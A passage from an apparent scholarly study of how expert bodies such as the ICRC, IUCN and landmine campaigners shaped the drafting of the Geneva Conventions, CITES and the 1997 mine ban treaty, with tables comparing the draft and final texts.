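The rules on war crimes had a much shorter history before the conference. The 1929 convention on the wounded had only required governments to propose the necessary criminal laws to their parliaments, and most had done too little. The Red Cross conference in Stockholm asked the ICRC to keep working on the problem and submit proposals "to a later Conference", without specifying which one. The ICRC decided it needed lawyers for this work.

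Four of the experts came to Geneva in December 1948. Hersch Lauterpacht taught international law at Cambridge, Colonel Phillimore had been on the British prosecution team at Nuremberg, Captain Mouton was a Dutch judge, and Jean Graven was a law professor in Geneva. Max Huber, a former president of the ICRC, chaired the meeting. They and ICRC staff wrote four articles, which the ICRC sent to governments in its February 1949 comments, about two months before the conference.

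| ICRC's articles, February 1949 | Treaty, August 1949 |
|---|---|
| States must provide penalties for every breach | States must provide criminal penalties for grave breaches and suppress the others |
| Grave breaches are "crimes against the law of nations", with an open list of examples | The treaty calls them "grave breaches" only and gives a closed list |
| Any party's courts may try suspects, or an international court that the party has accepted; a state must be able to extradite suspects it doesn't try | Each party must search for suspects of any nationality and try them or hand them over |
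| A superior's order is no defence if the accused had reasonable grounds to know that the act was a breach | No rule on superior orders |
| The accused have a right to a fair trial and defence | The same right, in a shorter form |

The articles were partly a compromise between legal traditions. British courts could punish some acts under general principles without a specific law, while continental courts required one for any penalty. The experts therefore wanted a written legal basis for any future trial. The 1945 agreement that set up the Nuremberg tribunal had allowed superior orders only as a reason for a lighter sentence, and the experts deliberately chose a more lenient rule. They also thought that, from a humane point of view, punishing criminals unjustly was worse than leaving them unpunished.

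At the conference, the Dutch delegation, which included Mouton, took up the experts' articles, and ten delegations, including the American, British and French, then agreed on a joint amendment. It dropped the international court and the rule on superior orders, leaving the question of whether orders excused a soldier to national law. The amendment was stronger than the experts' version in one respect, because it required states to search for suspects.

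This is better evidence of expert influence than the civil war clause. Governments had not spent two years screening the articles, yet the duty to try or hand over suspects and the guarantee of a fair trial both reached the treaty within eight months. But the experts had ties to governments. Phillimore had prosecuted for Britain, and Mouton represented a government after working with the ICRC. States had also just held the Nuremberg trials, and van Dijk argues that the delegates could not ignore them as precedents. The delegates might well have written something similar without the ICRC, but perhaps not in time for August 1949.

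### Pictet's account and the archives

Pictet himself gave the most influential early account of the drafting. In journals and newspapers after 1949, he stressed the conventions' humanitarian origins and the ICRC's central role. He admitted some shortcomings but presented the process as inclusive.

Van Dijk agrees with Pictet that the ICRC created many of the most important proposals, especially in the early stages. Its ideas soon came to seem like obvious responses to the war. The ICRC's position at the conference was much weaker. Pictet had no vote and took a direct part only in the discussions on the First and Second Conventions, which mattered less than the new rules on civilians. Bugnion writes in *The Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* that ICRC experts attended every meeting as advisers. This is compatible with Pictet's limited role, since the ICRC had other experts there.

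The archives also show that other people did work that later histories credited to the ICRC. Georges Cahen-Salvador, a French delegate, brought the concept of rights into the drafts. The Soviet delegation often supported the ICRC's proposals, which surprised many who knew how bad relations between the two had been during the war.

Holocaust survivors had proposed that the new convention count a state's own persecuted nationals, such as German Jews, as victims of war. Van Dijk's most damaging finding is that the ICRC removed this idea from its list of priorities and frustrated attempts to restore it, because it expected fierce opposition from the great powers. Article 4 of the convention on civilians broadly defines the people it protects as those in the hands of a state other than their own, so German Jews in Germany would not have been covered.

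Van Dijk concludes that the ICRC was willing to put its own interests ahead of those of vulnerable minorities. If so, this comes close to capture. But the ICRC also had good reason to fear for the treaty. Britain seriously considered walking out of the conference, and both Britain and the United States thought about not ratifying the convention on civilians, or not even signing it. At several points the ICRC considered dropping that convention to keep the great powers involved.

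The ICRC would have made the same cut whether it wanted to stay important or wanted a treaty that included all the major powers, and it probably wanted both. Its harsher critics have a stronger case about the attempts to restore the proposal, because the ICRC could have left governments to reject those attempts.

### The Commentary

Soon after the conference, Pictet suggested that the ICRC write a guide to the conventions. The resulting *Commentary* appeared between 1952 and 1959 under his editorship, and several contributors had been on the drafting team. Governments had not commissioned or approved it as an official interpretation. Lawyers still came to treat it as the authoritative account of what the treaties meant and how they came about, although, as van Dijk points out, it gave one participant's view.

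The *Commentary* also contained a mistake about the civil war clause. It correctly reported that the ICRC's draft had referred to the convention's "principles", but it implied that the clause still used that word when it left Stockholm. Bartels shows that the text before the diplomatic conference used "provisions". Readers would therefore underestimate how much protection governments had refused to accept. A scholar pointed out the error in 1979, some 27 years after the first volume appeared. There is no sign that the error served the ICRC's interests, and it may have been carelessness.

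The effect on later interpretation matters more. The *Commentary* urged the widest possible application of Common Article 3, whereas the committee's 1949 report had described something close to a full-scale civil war. Courts have since moved towards the ICRC's view. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the article's rules were a minimum standard for all armed conflicts, and the US Supreme Court applied them to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Bartels cites one critic who thinks this distorts what the delegates agreed.

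The ICRC thus appears to have regained, through interpretation, part of what it lost at the conference. It is hard to say how much the *Commentary* contributed, because human rights law and public revulsion at civil wars were also influencing judges in the same direction. The ICRC continues this work by replacing the old volumes with updated ones, most recently the one on civilians.

### The roles the ICRC gave itself

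The 1949 conventions mention the ICRC by name in several places besides the tracing agency. Its own drafts already contained some of these roles.

- **Offering help.** The ICRC's 1948 draft on the wounded provided that nothing in the convention should obstruct its humanitarian work, as long as the parties to the conflict consented. The 1929 convention on prisoners already had a similar rule. In the final text, governments added "any other impartial humanitarian organization".
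- **Replacing a protecting power.** A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one side's interests in enemy territory. If there was none, the draft obliged the detaining side to invite a neutral state or a humanitarian agency "such as" the ICRC to take over. The final text has a similar rule.
- **Visiting prisoners.** The conventions on prisoners and civilians give ICRC delegates the same right of access to places of detention as protecting powers. The 1929 convention had guaranteed such visits only to protecting powers.
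- **Acting in civil wars.** Under Common Article 3, an impartial humanitarian body, again "such as" the ICRC, may offer its services to both sides. They are free to refuse.

The ICRC badly needed this recognition. After the war, critics accused it of failing to denounce the concentration camps, and the Soviet Union held it responsible for the fate of Soviet prisoners in German hands. Bugnion, who worked for the ICRC, writes that the conference's success transformed the ICRC's international standing.

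These roles are still hard to call capture, since few other organisations could have done the work in 1949. Governments also limited the privilege by giving other organisations the right to offer help and by keeping their own power to refuse it. Sometimes the limits were too strict for the prisoners' good. Van Dijk's article describes how the Soviet Union opposed stronger enforcement, including ICRC visits to its labour camps, and so weakened some of the protections it had helped create.

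### Two drafts that failed

The ICRC's earlier failures suggest that its drafting skill alone does not explain the success of 1949. In 1934 it brought a draft convention on enemy civilians to the International Conference of the Red Cross in Tokyo. The draft covered civilians in enemy territory or under occupation, as much of the Fourth Convention later would. Governments were slow to act on it. The Swiss government eventually called a diplomatic conference for early 1940 to consider the ICRC's drafts, but the war prevented it from meeting, and millions of civilians lived under occupation without a Geneva Convention specifically for civilians.

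The second failure came after the ICRC had gained experience and prestige. In 1956 it completed draft rules to limit the dangers that war posed to civilians, mainly from bombing. The rules would have banned weapons whose effects, including radioactive ones, could spread beyond the attacker's control. The Red Cross conference in New Delhi passed them on to governments in 1957, but governments did almost nothing with them.

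The subject was certainly harder. Western governments had already kept restrictions on indiscriminate bombing out of the 1949 conventions, and the 1956 rules threatened to restrict nuclear weapons as well. Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* quotes a 1965 cable in which the State Department told American delegates that such rules were outside the "normal scope of Red Cross activities". In 1967, the United States and Britain were still deliberately ignoring the ICRC's calls to revise the law.

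The Red Cross worked in much the same way each time but failed in 1934, succeeded in 1949 and failed again in 1956, so its competence can't explain the difference. A better explanation is whether enough governments supported the draft and could put pressure on the rest, though three cases on different subjects can't prove this.

Both failed drafts proved useful later. The ICRC had years of work on civilians to build on when the Second World War made the lack of a treaty look indefensible. States did not agree until 1977 that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, all of which the ICRC's 1956 draft had covered. By then, as Mantilla shows, newly independent and socialist states had a majority and were demanding new law. The United States and the Soviet Union responded by working together privately to make the wording more flexible,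 and the rules now require attackers to take only "feasible" precautions.

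## Drafting records: the conservation union and the wildlife trade treaty

CITES controls international trade in wild animals and plants, alive or dead, and in many products made from them. IUCN called for the treaty in 1963 and produced a series of drafts over the next eight years. The Red Cross drafts of 1934 and 1956 had failed because too few governments supported them, but IUCN had the backing of one powerful government, the United States, which rewrote the draft before the conference met.

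### From Nairobi to Washington

Governments had tried to control the wildlife trade before. A 1900 convention on African animals never entered into force because it required every signatory to ratify. Its 1933 successor entered into force but had few members, no secretariat and no body that could make decisions.

The idea of a global treaty grew out of a side meeting at a 1961 conference in Arusha, in what is now Tanzania. Lee Talbot, an American who had been IUCN's first staff ecologist, gathered wildlife officials from African countries there. Talbot told Cassel (2013) that the officials traced poaching to demand in Europe and the United States, and that he proposed a trade convention in response. In 1963, IUCN's General Assembly in Nairobi passed a resolution calling for such a convention.

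IUCN's Environmental Law Centre in Bonn prepared the drafts, according to Reeve in *Primary Rules*. An anniversary history from the treaty's secretariat, CITES (2003), dates the first draft to 1964 and the formal versions to 1967, 1969 and 1971. IUCN sent the formal versions to all members of the United Nations. A proposed list of species first appeared in 1969. By 1971, 39 governments and 18 non-governmental organisations had commented. IUCN had sent its drafts to almost 100 countries, so most governments apparently did not comment.

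In January 1972, IUCN seemed to think the work was nearly finished. IUCN's *A convention for species threatened by trade* (1972) welcomed a conference that the US government would hold in Washington that April, "based on the IUCN draft". The 1972 UN environment conference in Stockholm also called for a conference to adopt a treaty before the Washington conference finally opened in February 1973. By then, the basic text was American. IUCN's *Trade Measures in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2000) explains that the United States had combined IUCN's latest draft with alternative proposals from Kenya and other African countries.

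Delegates from 80 countries debated the text for three weeks. Twenty-one countries signed the treaty on 3 March 1973, and it entered into force on 1 July 1975, after ten had ratified it.

### Washington's own reasons

The United States had its own reasons to want a treaty. A 1969 law banned imports of species officially listed as threatened with extinction worldwide, except for science or breeding. This put American fur and leather companies at a disadvantage, since their foreign competitors could still buy the same skins. To remove this disadvantage, the law required the government to encourage similar laws abroad and to seek an international meeting to conclude a binding convention.

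IUCN had circulated drafts for years without getting a conference, but one was held less than four years after the law passed. The conservation journal Oryx, in *Convention to Control the Rare Animal Trade*, wrote at the time that the United States had "master-minded" the conference. The law also changed the fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model, which is the outcome if no treaty is agreed. A country that sold skins to American buyers could no longer keep free trade by refusing a treaty, because it would still face American import bans on which it had no vote. A treaty that gave it a vote may have looked better.

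However, IUCN had been asking for a treaty since 1963, so it can't have taken the idea from the 1969 law. IUCN may even have influenced the law. Talbot told Cassel that he was advising a congressional committee in 1969 and that "we actually got a line" about the conference into the law. In November of that year he also chaired the committee on IUCN's programme and budget, according to the minutes in IUCN's *Tenth General Assembly* (1970). In 1970 he moved to the White House's new environmental council, where he helped develop the draft further and travelled to Africa and Europe to win support for it.

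By January 1972, the US Department of the Interior had lent IUCN an endangered-species specialist, Harry Goodwin, whose duties included work on the draft convention. IUCN later provided the staff for the Washington conference.

Talbot recalled these events more than forty years later, in an article that called him the treaty's founding father. *A Personal Perspective on the Endangered Species Act*, his memoir from the same year, calls the 1969 law inadequate and does not mention the line about a conference. His claim to have influenced the law is therefore weaker evidence than his committee post and Goodwin's secondment, which IUCN recorded at the time. These overlapping roles make it hard to separate the expert body from the government.

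IUCN had no power to convene a conference of states, so it needed a government like the United States to do it. The United States may not have needed IUCN, since American officials could have written their own text. But they would have started without IUCN's years of consultation, and other countries might have trusted the result less.

### Permits and lists

The treaty regulates trade through permits. Each member country, or party, appoints a management authority to issue them and a scientific authority to advise on whether trade would harm the species. Customs officers check the permits at the border. How strict the rules are depends on which of three lists, called appendices, the species is on.

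Appendix I lists species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. The treaty bans commercial trade in them, with narrow exceptions. A zoo that wants a wild animal from this list needs an import permit from its own country and an export permit from the animal's country. The exporting country must find that the export won't harm the species' survival and that nobody broke its laws to catch the animal. The importing country must be satisfied that the purpose isn't primarily commercial.

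Appendix II covers species that could become threatened if trade were uncontrolled, along with species that look too much like them to tell apart. Companies can trade in these species commercially if they have an export permit. Most listed species are in this appendix. In 2003 it held over 1,400 animal species and 22,000 plant species, while Appendix I had almost 600 animals and about 300 plants.

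Any party that protects a species at home can add it to Appendix III to get other countries' help. Oryx expected Mongolia to do this for the mute swan, which was very rare there.

### What governments changed

The table compares IUCN's own summary of its last draft with the treaty that governments signed fourteen months later.

| Subject | IUCN's draft, January 1972 | Treaty, March 1973 |
|---|---|---|
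| Levels of control | Two: export permits for declining species, and a near-ban for those threatened with extinction | Similar two levels, plus a third list for species that one country protects |
| Who decides which species are covered | The states that join | Two-thirds of the parties voting, for Appendices I and II; any single party, for Appendix III |
| Permitted trade in the most threatened species | Only for scientific purposes that both countries consider legitimate | For purposes that are not primarily commercial |
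| Species declining in only one country | No special provision, because IUCN thought such cases were rare | Parties can list a subspecies or a geographically separate population |

IUCN had already accepted that governments, rather than scientists, would choose the species. It also assured exporting countries that they would be "left in control of their resources". The treaty gives them less control than that suggests, because a two-thirds majority can ban commercial trade in a species even if every country where it lives votes against the ban.

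An outvoted country can enter a reservation within 90 days and then counts as a non-party for that species. Sands and Bedecarré (1990), in *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*, explain why this only partly frees the country from the decision. It can trade freely with non-parties and with parties that have made the same reservation, but from 1981 the parties banned commercial trade in Appendix I species between countries with a reservation and those without one. A reservation is therefore most useful when the main buyers make it too, and by 1987 Japan had made 14 for Appendix I species alone.

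Some of the changes made the treaty looser and others made it stricter. Allowing trade for any purpose that was not primarily commercial permitted more than scientific uses, and hunters' trophies later became an important example. The provision on separate populations was stricter than IUCN had proposed. Critics had complained that the draft would not protect a species that was declining in one country but abundant elsewhere. IUCN had replied that this hardly ever happened with traded species, but governments evidently agreed with the critics.

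It is unclear who made each change. Some may have come from the United States, some from Kenya's proposals, and some from the three weeks of debate. Talbot recalled that Kenya wanted a stronger treaty than the one the conference agreed on.

IUCN's 1972 summary also shows unusually directly that experts anticipated what states would accept. Some conservationists opposed the draft as too weak. IUCN replied that a stronger treaty was possible only if all nations agreed, and that "some have already made it clear that they will not". It added that the treaty would matter only if the main exporters and importers of wildlife joined. IUCN therefore chose wide membership over strict rules, though on separate populations it may have asked for less than it could have got.

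### Words without thresholds

The treaty's most important test is whether a species is "threatened with extinction". Favre (1987), in *Tension Points Within the Language of the CITES Treaty*, notes that the text sets no threshold for this. One country could argue that a species qualified after losing a tenth of its population, while another could argue that it didn't qualify after losing half. Favre was a law professor who also sat on the board of an animal protection group, but his examples come mainly from the official record of the parties' meetings.

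The best known of them concerns the gyrfalcon, a large Arctic bird of prey. In 1985, Denmark and Norway proposed putting the North American gyrfalcon on Appendix I. The two main countries where the bird lived were Canada and the United States. Canada replied that its quotas already kept the trade from affecting the population, and the United States argued that the population was stable. The parties listed it anyway, by 28 votes to 13. The proposal needed a two-thirds majority, or 28 of the 41 votes cast, so it would have failed if one supporter had voted against it.

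The parties required little evidence for some other listings at the same meeting. They put two species of Asian frog on Appendix II because exports of frozen frogs' legs had risen sharply, although nobody had surveyed the frogs. They put a macaw on Appendix I by 28 votes to 4 after Switzerland noted that only two of the 15 countries where it lived had supplied population data. Early listings may have saved some species before the evidence was complete, but Favre also writes that the first lists included species that did not belong on them.

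The treaty text gives even less guidance on removing a species. Under Article XV, the parties can remove a species from the appendices by the same vote they use to add one, but the treaty sets no standard for when they should. A species that recovered could therefore stay on Appendix I indefinitely.

Customs officers also had problems with the phrase "readily recognizable". The treaty covers any readily recognizable part of many listed species, without specifying who must be able to recognise it. An officer looking at a jar of powdered bear gall bladder, which sold for as much as $330 an ounce, could not easily tell that it came from a bear. Each country decided for itself which products counted, so an importing country could demand papers that the exporting country thought unnecessary.

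The reservation clause was also flawed, because a party that objected to moving a species from Appendix II to the stricter Appendix I became a non-party for that species. Read literally, this freed the party even from the Appendix II rules it had been following. France took this view of saltwater crocodiles in 1979. It kept controlling trade in a less endangered population that had stayed on Appendix II, but treated trade in the more endangered populations as outside the convention.

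IUCN is probably responsible for some of this vagueness. Its 1972 summary used "threatened with extinction" as the test for the near-ban, apparently without defining it. But the 1969 American law relied on a similar idea, and governments had plenty of chances to add a definition. Scientists may also have lacked the data to justify a single numerical threshold for whales, orchids and frogs. Researchers drafting AI treaties have a similar problem when they set thresholds for the models their rules would cover.

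### Repairs by resolution

The parties began fixing the text at their first meeting, in Berne in 1976. The Berne criteria ranked the kinds of evidence that could justify a listing. Repeated scientific surveys showing a decline were best, but non-scientists' reports of heavy trade or habitat loss could be enough. The criteria still set no rate of decline at which a species counted as threatened.

The parties required much more for removing a species or moving it to a weaker list: a well-documented population survey, evidence of recovery and an analysis of likely trade. This made it much easier to add a species to Appendix I than to remove it. Poor countries often could not afford the surveys. Parties still made 35 proposals to remove or downgrade species at the 1985 meeting, compared with 27 for new Appendix I listings.

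In 1992 the parties decided to replace the Berne criteria and asked IUCN to prepare the first draft of new ones. Governments revised the draft and adopted it in 1994. The treaty had left open how to judge the risk of extinction, and the new criteria finally included numerical guidelines for doing so. Parties could still rely on estimates and projections instead of precise surveys.

The parties usually preferred resolutions to formal amendments, which were slow to take effect. They adopted an amendment on the treaty's finances in 1979, but it did not enter into force until 1987. A 1983 amendment to let regional organisations such as the European Economic Community join still lacked enough acceptances twenty years later.

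Some resolutions came close to changing the treaty. For certain species, including all the plants on Appendix II, the text covered only the parts and products that the parties had specified. In 1979 the parties reversed this, so that the treaty covered all parts and products except those they had exempted. Favre thought the change needed a formal amendment, although governments seemed to accept it. A country that had ratified the original wording was then expected to control far more goods, without having ratified the change. The parties also recommended in 1983 that countries making a reservation like France's keep applying the Appendix II rules.

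The text of CITES has hardly changed, which the treaty's own history credits to the drafters' "wisdom and vision." But by 2003 the parties had passed 235 resolutions, 71 of which were still in effect. Some dealt with new problems, but others filled gaps that a more careful text would have avoided. The drafters' better idea was to keep the lists separate from the main text and create a regular conference that could update them, which the 1933 treaty lacked.

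### What the text gave outside experts

Two articles of the treaty give non-governmental bodies a role, but neither reserves a role for IUCN. Article XI(7) admits observers to the parties' meetings if they are technically qualified in protecting, conserving or managing wildlife. National organisations also need their own government's approval. Observers can speak but not vote, and the conference can exclude them only if at least a third of the parties present object. Article XII lets the secretariat seek help from suitable technical bodies, governmental or not.

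IUCN fitted both descriptions well, and in 1973 Oryx expressed the hope that the new secretariat would use IUCN's specialised knowledge. By 1981 the secretariat had offices in the headquarters IUCN shared with the World Wildlife Fund and could draw on the members of IUCN's species commission. Since 1987, IUCN and TRAFFIC, which monitors the wildlife trade, have published an analysis of each proposal to change the appendices, so governments vote with advice from the organisation that first proposed the treaty.

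There is little basis for calling these roles self-assigned. IUCN's summary of its 1972 draft mentions neither observers nor help for the secretariat, whereas the ICRC's own drafts named the ICRC. IUCN gained influence mostly because the parties and the secretariat chose to use its expertise.

The wording also let in IUCN's opponents, because a fur traders' association can argue that it is qualified in managing wildlife. IUCN's *A Convention Comes of Age* (1981) describes associations of fur, ivory and pet traders preparing to attend the 1981 meeting with the same rights as conservation groups. It also reports that conservationists had pressed for trade controls on two kinds of seal, but that Canada and Norway seemed to have blocked the proposal easily. Eight non-governmental organisations attended the first conference in 1976, and more than 100 attended in 1985.

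Conservation groups have probably had most influence when many governments were already sympathetic. In 1989 the parties voted 76 to 11 to move the African elephant to Appendix I, to stop the ivory trade. Sands and Bedecarré describe campaigners monitoring the ban and challenging the countries that made reservations. They sympathised with the campaigners and thanked Greenpeace and World Wide Fund for Nature staff for their help. Their article also shows that this influence had limits, since the campaigners could not stop those reservations.

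### Whose view of wildlife

Critics have long complained that the treaty reflects how rich countries see wildlife. Favre (1993) wrote in *Debate Within the CITES Community* that it was based on the perceptions of North American and European drafters in the 1960s. A European or American voter might value a living elephant for its beauty, while a farmer whose crops it tramples may want some income in return for tolerating it. The treaty was written before paying people to conserve wildlife was a common idea, and none of its articles mentions that trade might help a species.

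The drafting history supports only part of this complaint. IUCN's lawyers worked in Bonn and the final draft came from Washington, but the proposal began with African officials, and the basic text included African ideas. Kenya wanted stricter rules. African governments have also disagreed among themselves. A group of southern African countries, led by Zimbabwe, opposed the ivory ban and pressed for more trade. By 1981, developing countries made up two-thirds of the parties, so if they had agreed, they could have come close to changing the lists on their own.

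IUCN's draft did not try to stop all trade either. Its 1972 summary referred to "rational use on a sustainable yield basis" and to the value of wildlife to developing economies. The parties to the treaty introduced one of the rules that most burdened poor exporting countries in 1976, when they required costly surveys before those countries could resume trade.

Supporters of CITES can also point to its reforms. In 1981 the parties set conditions for ranching, in which a business raises animals taken from the wild and sells their products. In 1983 they let seven African countries export small quotas of leopard skins as personal trophies, so that the income came from visiting hunters. In 1985 they approved a quota system for Nile crocodiles by 40 votes to 2. In a 1992 resolution, they recognised that commercial trade could benefit both a species and local people if it stayed within safe limits.

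Even after these reforms, 't Sas-Rolfes (1997) judged in *Does CITES work?*, published by a free-market think tank, that the treaty mainly restricted trade and did little to enable it. Favre, by contrast, was sceptical of the reforms because he thought the treaty already allowed sustainable trade, since a country could issue export permits for Appendix II species whenever the trade did no harm. He also reported that some people involved in CITES feared that those who wanted to save species by making money from killing or capturing them were exploiters in disguise.

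Favre found IUCN's part in this dispute ironic. IUCN had sponsored the treaty, but in 1980 it began to promote sustainable use, and one of its specialist groups later drafted guidelines on it. Favre objected that these put the burden of proof on people who wanted to stop using a species, when he thought those who wanted to use it should first show that this was safe. Governments had written a cautious rule into the Berne criteria, while a group within the original drafting body was now proposing a less cautious one. An expert organisation's views at the time of drafting may therefore be a poor guide to its views twenty years later.

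### Effects on species

The treaty's membership grew from 21 signatories to 161 parties in 2003 and 177 in 2013. The parties held their twentieth regular conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in late 2025. They have also strengthened enforcement beyond what the treaty's text provided. Since 1985 they have recommended suspending wildlife trade with dozens of countries that broke the rules.

Evidence about the animals is harder to interpret. IUCN's 2000 report, written for the UN's environment programme, concluded that the treaty had greatly reduced trade in some species but had apparently failed three of the five rhinoceros species. IUCN had helped to create the treaty, so its admission of failures is more persuasive than its praise. The report was preliminary, and it warned that most studies had examined species already known to have problems, which may make the treaty look less effective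 than it is.

The report's economic analysis suggests why results vary. If buyers can easily switch to something else, as with many fashion goods, a ban can reduce both trade and smuggling. If they will pay almost any price, a ban may raise smugglers' profits. Talbot similarly told Cassel in 2013 that he thought controls worked well for things people bought to display, such as leopard skins, and badly for less visible uses such as traditional remedies.

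Reducing trade also doesn't guarantee that animal populations will grow, because many species decline when people destroy their habitat, which the treaty does not regulate. IUCN acknowledged this limit of its own draft in 1972. The draft deliberately left out habitat loss and other causes of decline within a country's borders, so a species can go extinct even if every party follows the rules.

### A second IUCN draft, on biodiversity

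In the 1980s, IUCN tried to repeat its success with CITES by drafting articles for a general treaty on biodiversity. The articles focused on conserving species and habitats and on how to pay for it. Governments took up the idea but negotiated from other texts and on a much wider agenda, including who could use a country's genetic resources and how to share the profits. The resulting 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity therefore draws much less on IUCN's wording than CITES does.

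Disputes over money may explain part of the difference. Jeff McNeely of IUCN complained in CITES's anniversary issue that talks on most environmental treaties of the 1992 generation had become stuck on who should pay how much. CITES had mainly required governments to run a permit system, and the most powerful of them already wanted one. The biodiversity treaty raised questions of property and aid on which rich and poor countries had opposing interests, and IUCN's knowledge of conservation could do little to settle them.

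## Negotiation records and participants' accounts: the landmine ban

The Austrian government wrote the three drafts that led to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which are mines that a person sets off by touching them or coming near. People often credit campaigners with the treaty, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), won the Nobel Peace Prize that year together with its coordinator, Jody Williams. Because the campaign did not write the drafts, its part in getting governments to negotiate is easier to separate from its part in choosing the words.

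### Putting a ban on the agenda

The ICRC had worked on mines long before the campaign began. Its failed 1956 rules would have required armies to map their minefields and hand over the maps once the fighting ended, as Dörmann and Maresca (2004) recount in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and Its Contribution*. The first binding international limits on mines took effect in 1983, in a protocol to a convention on conventional weapons. Civilian casualties still rose sharply later in the 1980s.

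The campaign began in October 1991, when the heads of an American veterans' group and a German aid organisation decided to form a worldwide movement. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda?* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) lists six founding members, three American and the others French, German and British. Between 40 and 70 NGOs came to the campaign's first conference in 1993, and by 1999 it claimed more than 1,300 members.

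Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, argues that NGOs brought landmines to governments' attention and then persuaded them to see the issue as humanitarian rather than military. As late as 1994, all states treated landmines as legal. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and less than three years later more than 120 states signed the treaty. Rutherford accepts that military interests can explain which states signed, since some needed mines more than others, but he doubts they can explain why governments took up a ban at all. The speed of the change supports his view. In the setter model's terms, the campaign seems to have moved many states' ideals before anyone had a draft to amend.

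The ICRC joined in with its first public campaign for a new law, launched in December 1995. Media companies donated space worth more than four million Swiss francs. The ICRC also commissioned a study of how useful mines were to armies, and its lawyers thought the study was particularly effective with military audiences.

Some of the campaigning relied on weak numbers. In *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, Rappert, Moyes and two colleagues (2012) cite the once prominent claim that 110 million mines were in the ground as an example of limited data coming to be treated as fact. Two of the four had led NGO work against other weapons, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weakness of the campaign's numbers. The US State Department estimated in 1998 that there were 59 to 69 million mines.

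### Leaving a forum that needed consensus

Governments first tried to fix the existing protocol. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with tighter restrictions, but armies could still use anti-personnel mines, and states could put off some of the new requirements for nine years. More than 40 governments already wanted a total ban, but the conference worked by consensus, so any member could block it.

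Canada then invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October. States chose their own status. The 50 that backed the goal came as full participants, and 24 others came as observers. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. *From Outside Contributors to Inside Participants* (Hill 2008), a law thesis based partly on interviews with participants, describes campaigners cheering while diplomats from friendly governments, whom Axworthy had not consulted, sat in silence.

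Some governments would have preferred to negotiate the ban in the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva, but talks there would probably not have produced a treaty. According to Borrie and Martin Randin (2005), in *Alternative Approaches in Multilateral Decision Making*, disagreements over priorities had deadlocked the Conference since 1997, and its rules offered no way to resolve them.

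In the earlier numerical example, consensus lets a state with an ideal of 1 block any rule stricter than 2. After the move, a treaty needs support from only two-thirds of the states that already want one, so that state can no longer block it, though it will probably stay outside.

Ninety-one countries took part in the final conference, held in Oslo in September 1997, and 38 observed. Norway's rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote where consensus failed, and only states that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a ban, agreed in Brussels that June, could vote. The organisers had therefore excluded most committed opponents from voting before the negotiation began. In their defence, any government could have endorsed the declaration, and the UN General Assembly had voted in December 1996, by 157 to none with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban treaty "vigorously".

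### Who could speak and who could propose text

Canada originally wanted NGOs to take part in the 1996 meeting on equal terms with governments. Other countries accused it of "selling out to the NGOs", so the meeting had separate sessions for governments and NGOs. However, 15 governments included NGO members in their delegations.

The campaign had observer status at Oslo. Its representatives could attend every session and speak, but they could not vote or formally propose treaty language, so they suggested wording to delegates outside the meetings. More than 225 campaigners came, and the campaign had an office on the conference site. The ICRC was also an observer and submitted formal comments on the drafts.

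The campaign had written its own draft treaty and offered text at a meeting in Vienna in February 1997. Hill thinks NGOs influenced the final wording significantly, but she notes that nobody consistently documented their drafting suggestions. It is therefore hard to trace the campaign's wording into the Austrian text the way one can trace the ICRC's into the Geneva Conventions.

### Whose wording won

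Austria circulated its first draft a few weeks after the 1996 Ottawa conference, borrowing from the landmine protocol and the 1992 treaty banning chemical weapons. It issued a second draft in March 1997, after the Vienna meeting, and the Brussels conference sent a third draft to Oslo. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) gives the best account of the changes and is the basis for the table. Maslen and Herby were both on the ICRC's delegation at Oslo.

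| Subject | First Austrian draft, 1996 | Adopted text, September 1997 | Where the adopted wording came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an anti-personnel mine | "Primarily designed" for a person to set off | "Primarily" removed | The ICRC and the campaign |
| Anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices | No separate exemption | Exempt | Germany and over 20 other delegations; Britain added a phrase |
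| Help for victims | Apparently none, even in the third draft | Members able to help must do so | The ICRC; the campaign added social and economic reintegration |
| Checking compliance | Some reporting duties | More reporting, and fact-finding missions | A compromise between governments |
| Clearing mined land | Five years, with two more on request | Ten years, with extensions of up to ten | Largely the ICRC |
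| Destroying stockpiles | One year, with one more on request | Four years | Governments |
| Reservations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Austria |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice, if "supreme interests" are at risk | Six months' notice, but no effect during an armed conflict | A compromise close to a Mexican proposal |

The word "primarily" came from the 1996 protocol. The ICRC feared that a government could use it to keep an obvious anti-personnel mine by claiming the mine had another main purpose. At Vienna, governments were about evenly divided on whether to keep the definition. More of those leading the process then came to share the ICRC's view, and Austria dropped the word from its second draft. Sweden and Britain raised doubts in Brussels, but the word stayed out.

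The ICRC had opposed the same word in the protocol negotiations and lost, but it won less than a year later with the same argument. Its legal skill had hardly changed in that time, so the new forum and the governments that controlled it probably made the difference.

The outsiders removed the vague word "primarily", but governments kept the weapon they had wanted it to protect, anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices. These devices blow up a mine when someone tries to move or disarm it. Without "primarily", the ban might have covered such mines, because a person could set them off. Austria therefore exempted them, in words that closely followed a statement by Germany and more than 20 other delegations about what "primarily" had meant in the protocol.

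At Oslo, Britain extended the definition of an anti-handling device to cover one that responds to an attempt to "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. The word "intentionally" also supports a limit that several states wanted. On their reading, a mine so sensitive that an innocent touch sets it off is an anti-personnel mine and is banned by the treaty. This isn't explicit in the text, and the ICRC could only promise to monitor how armies applied the definition.

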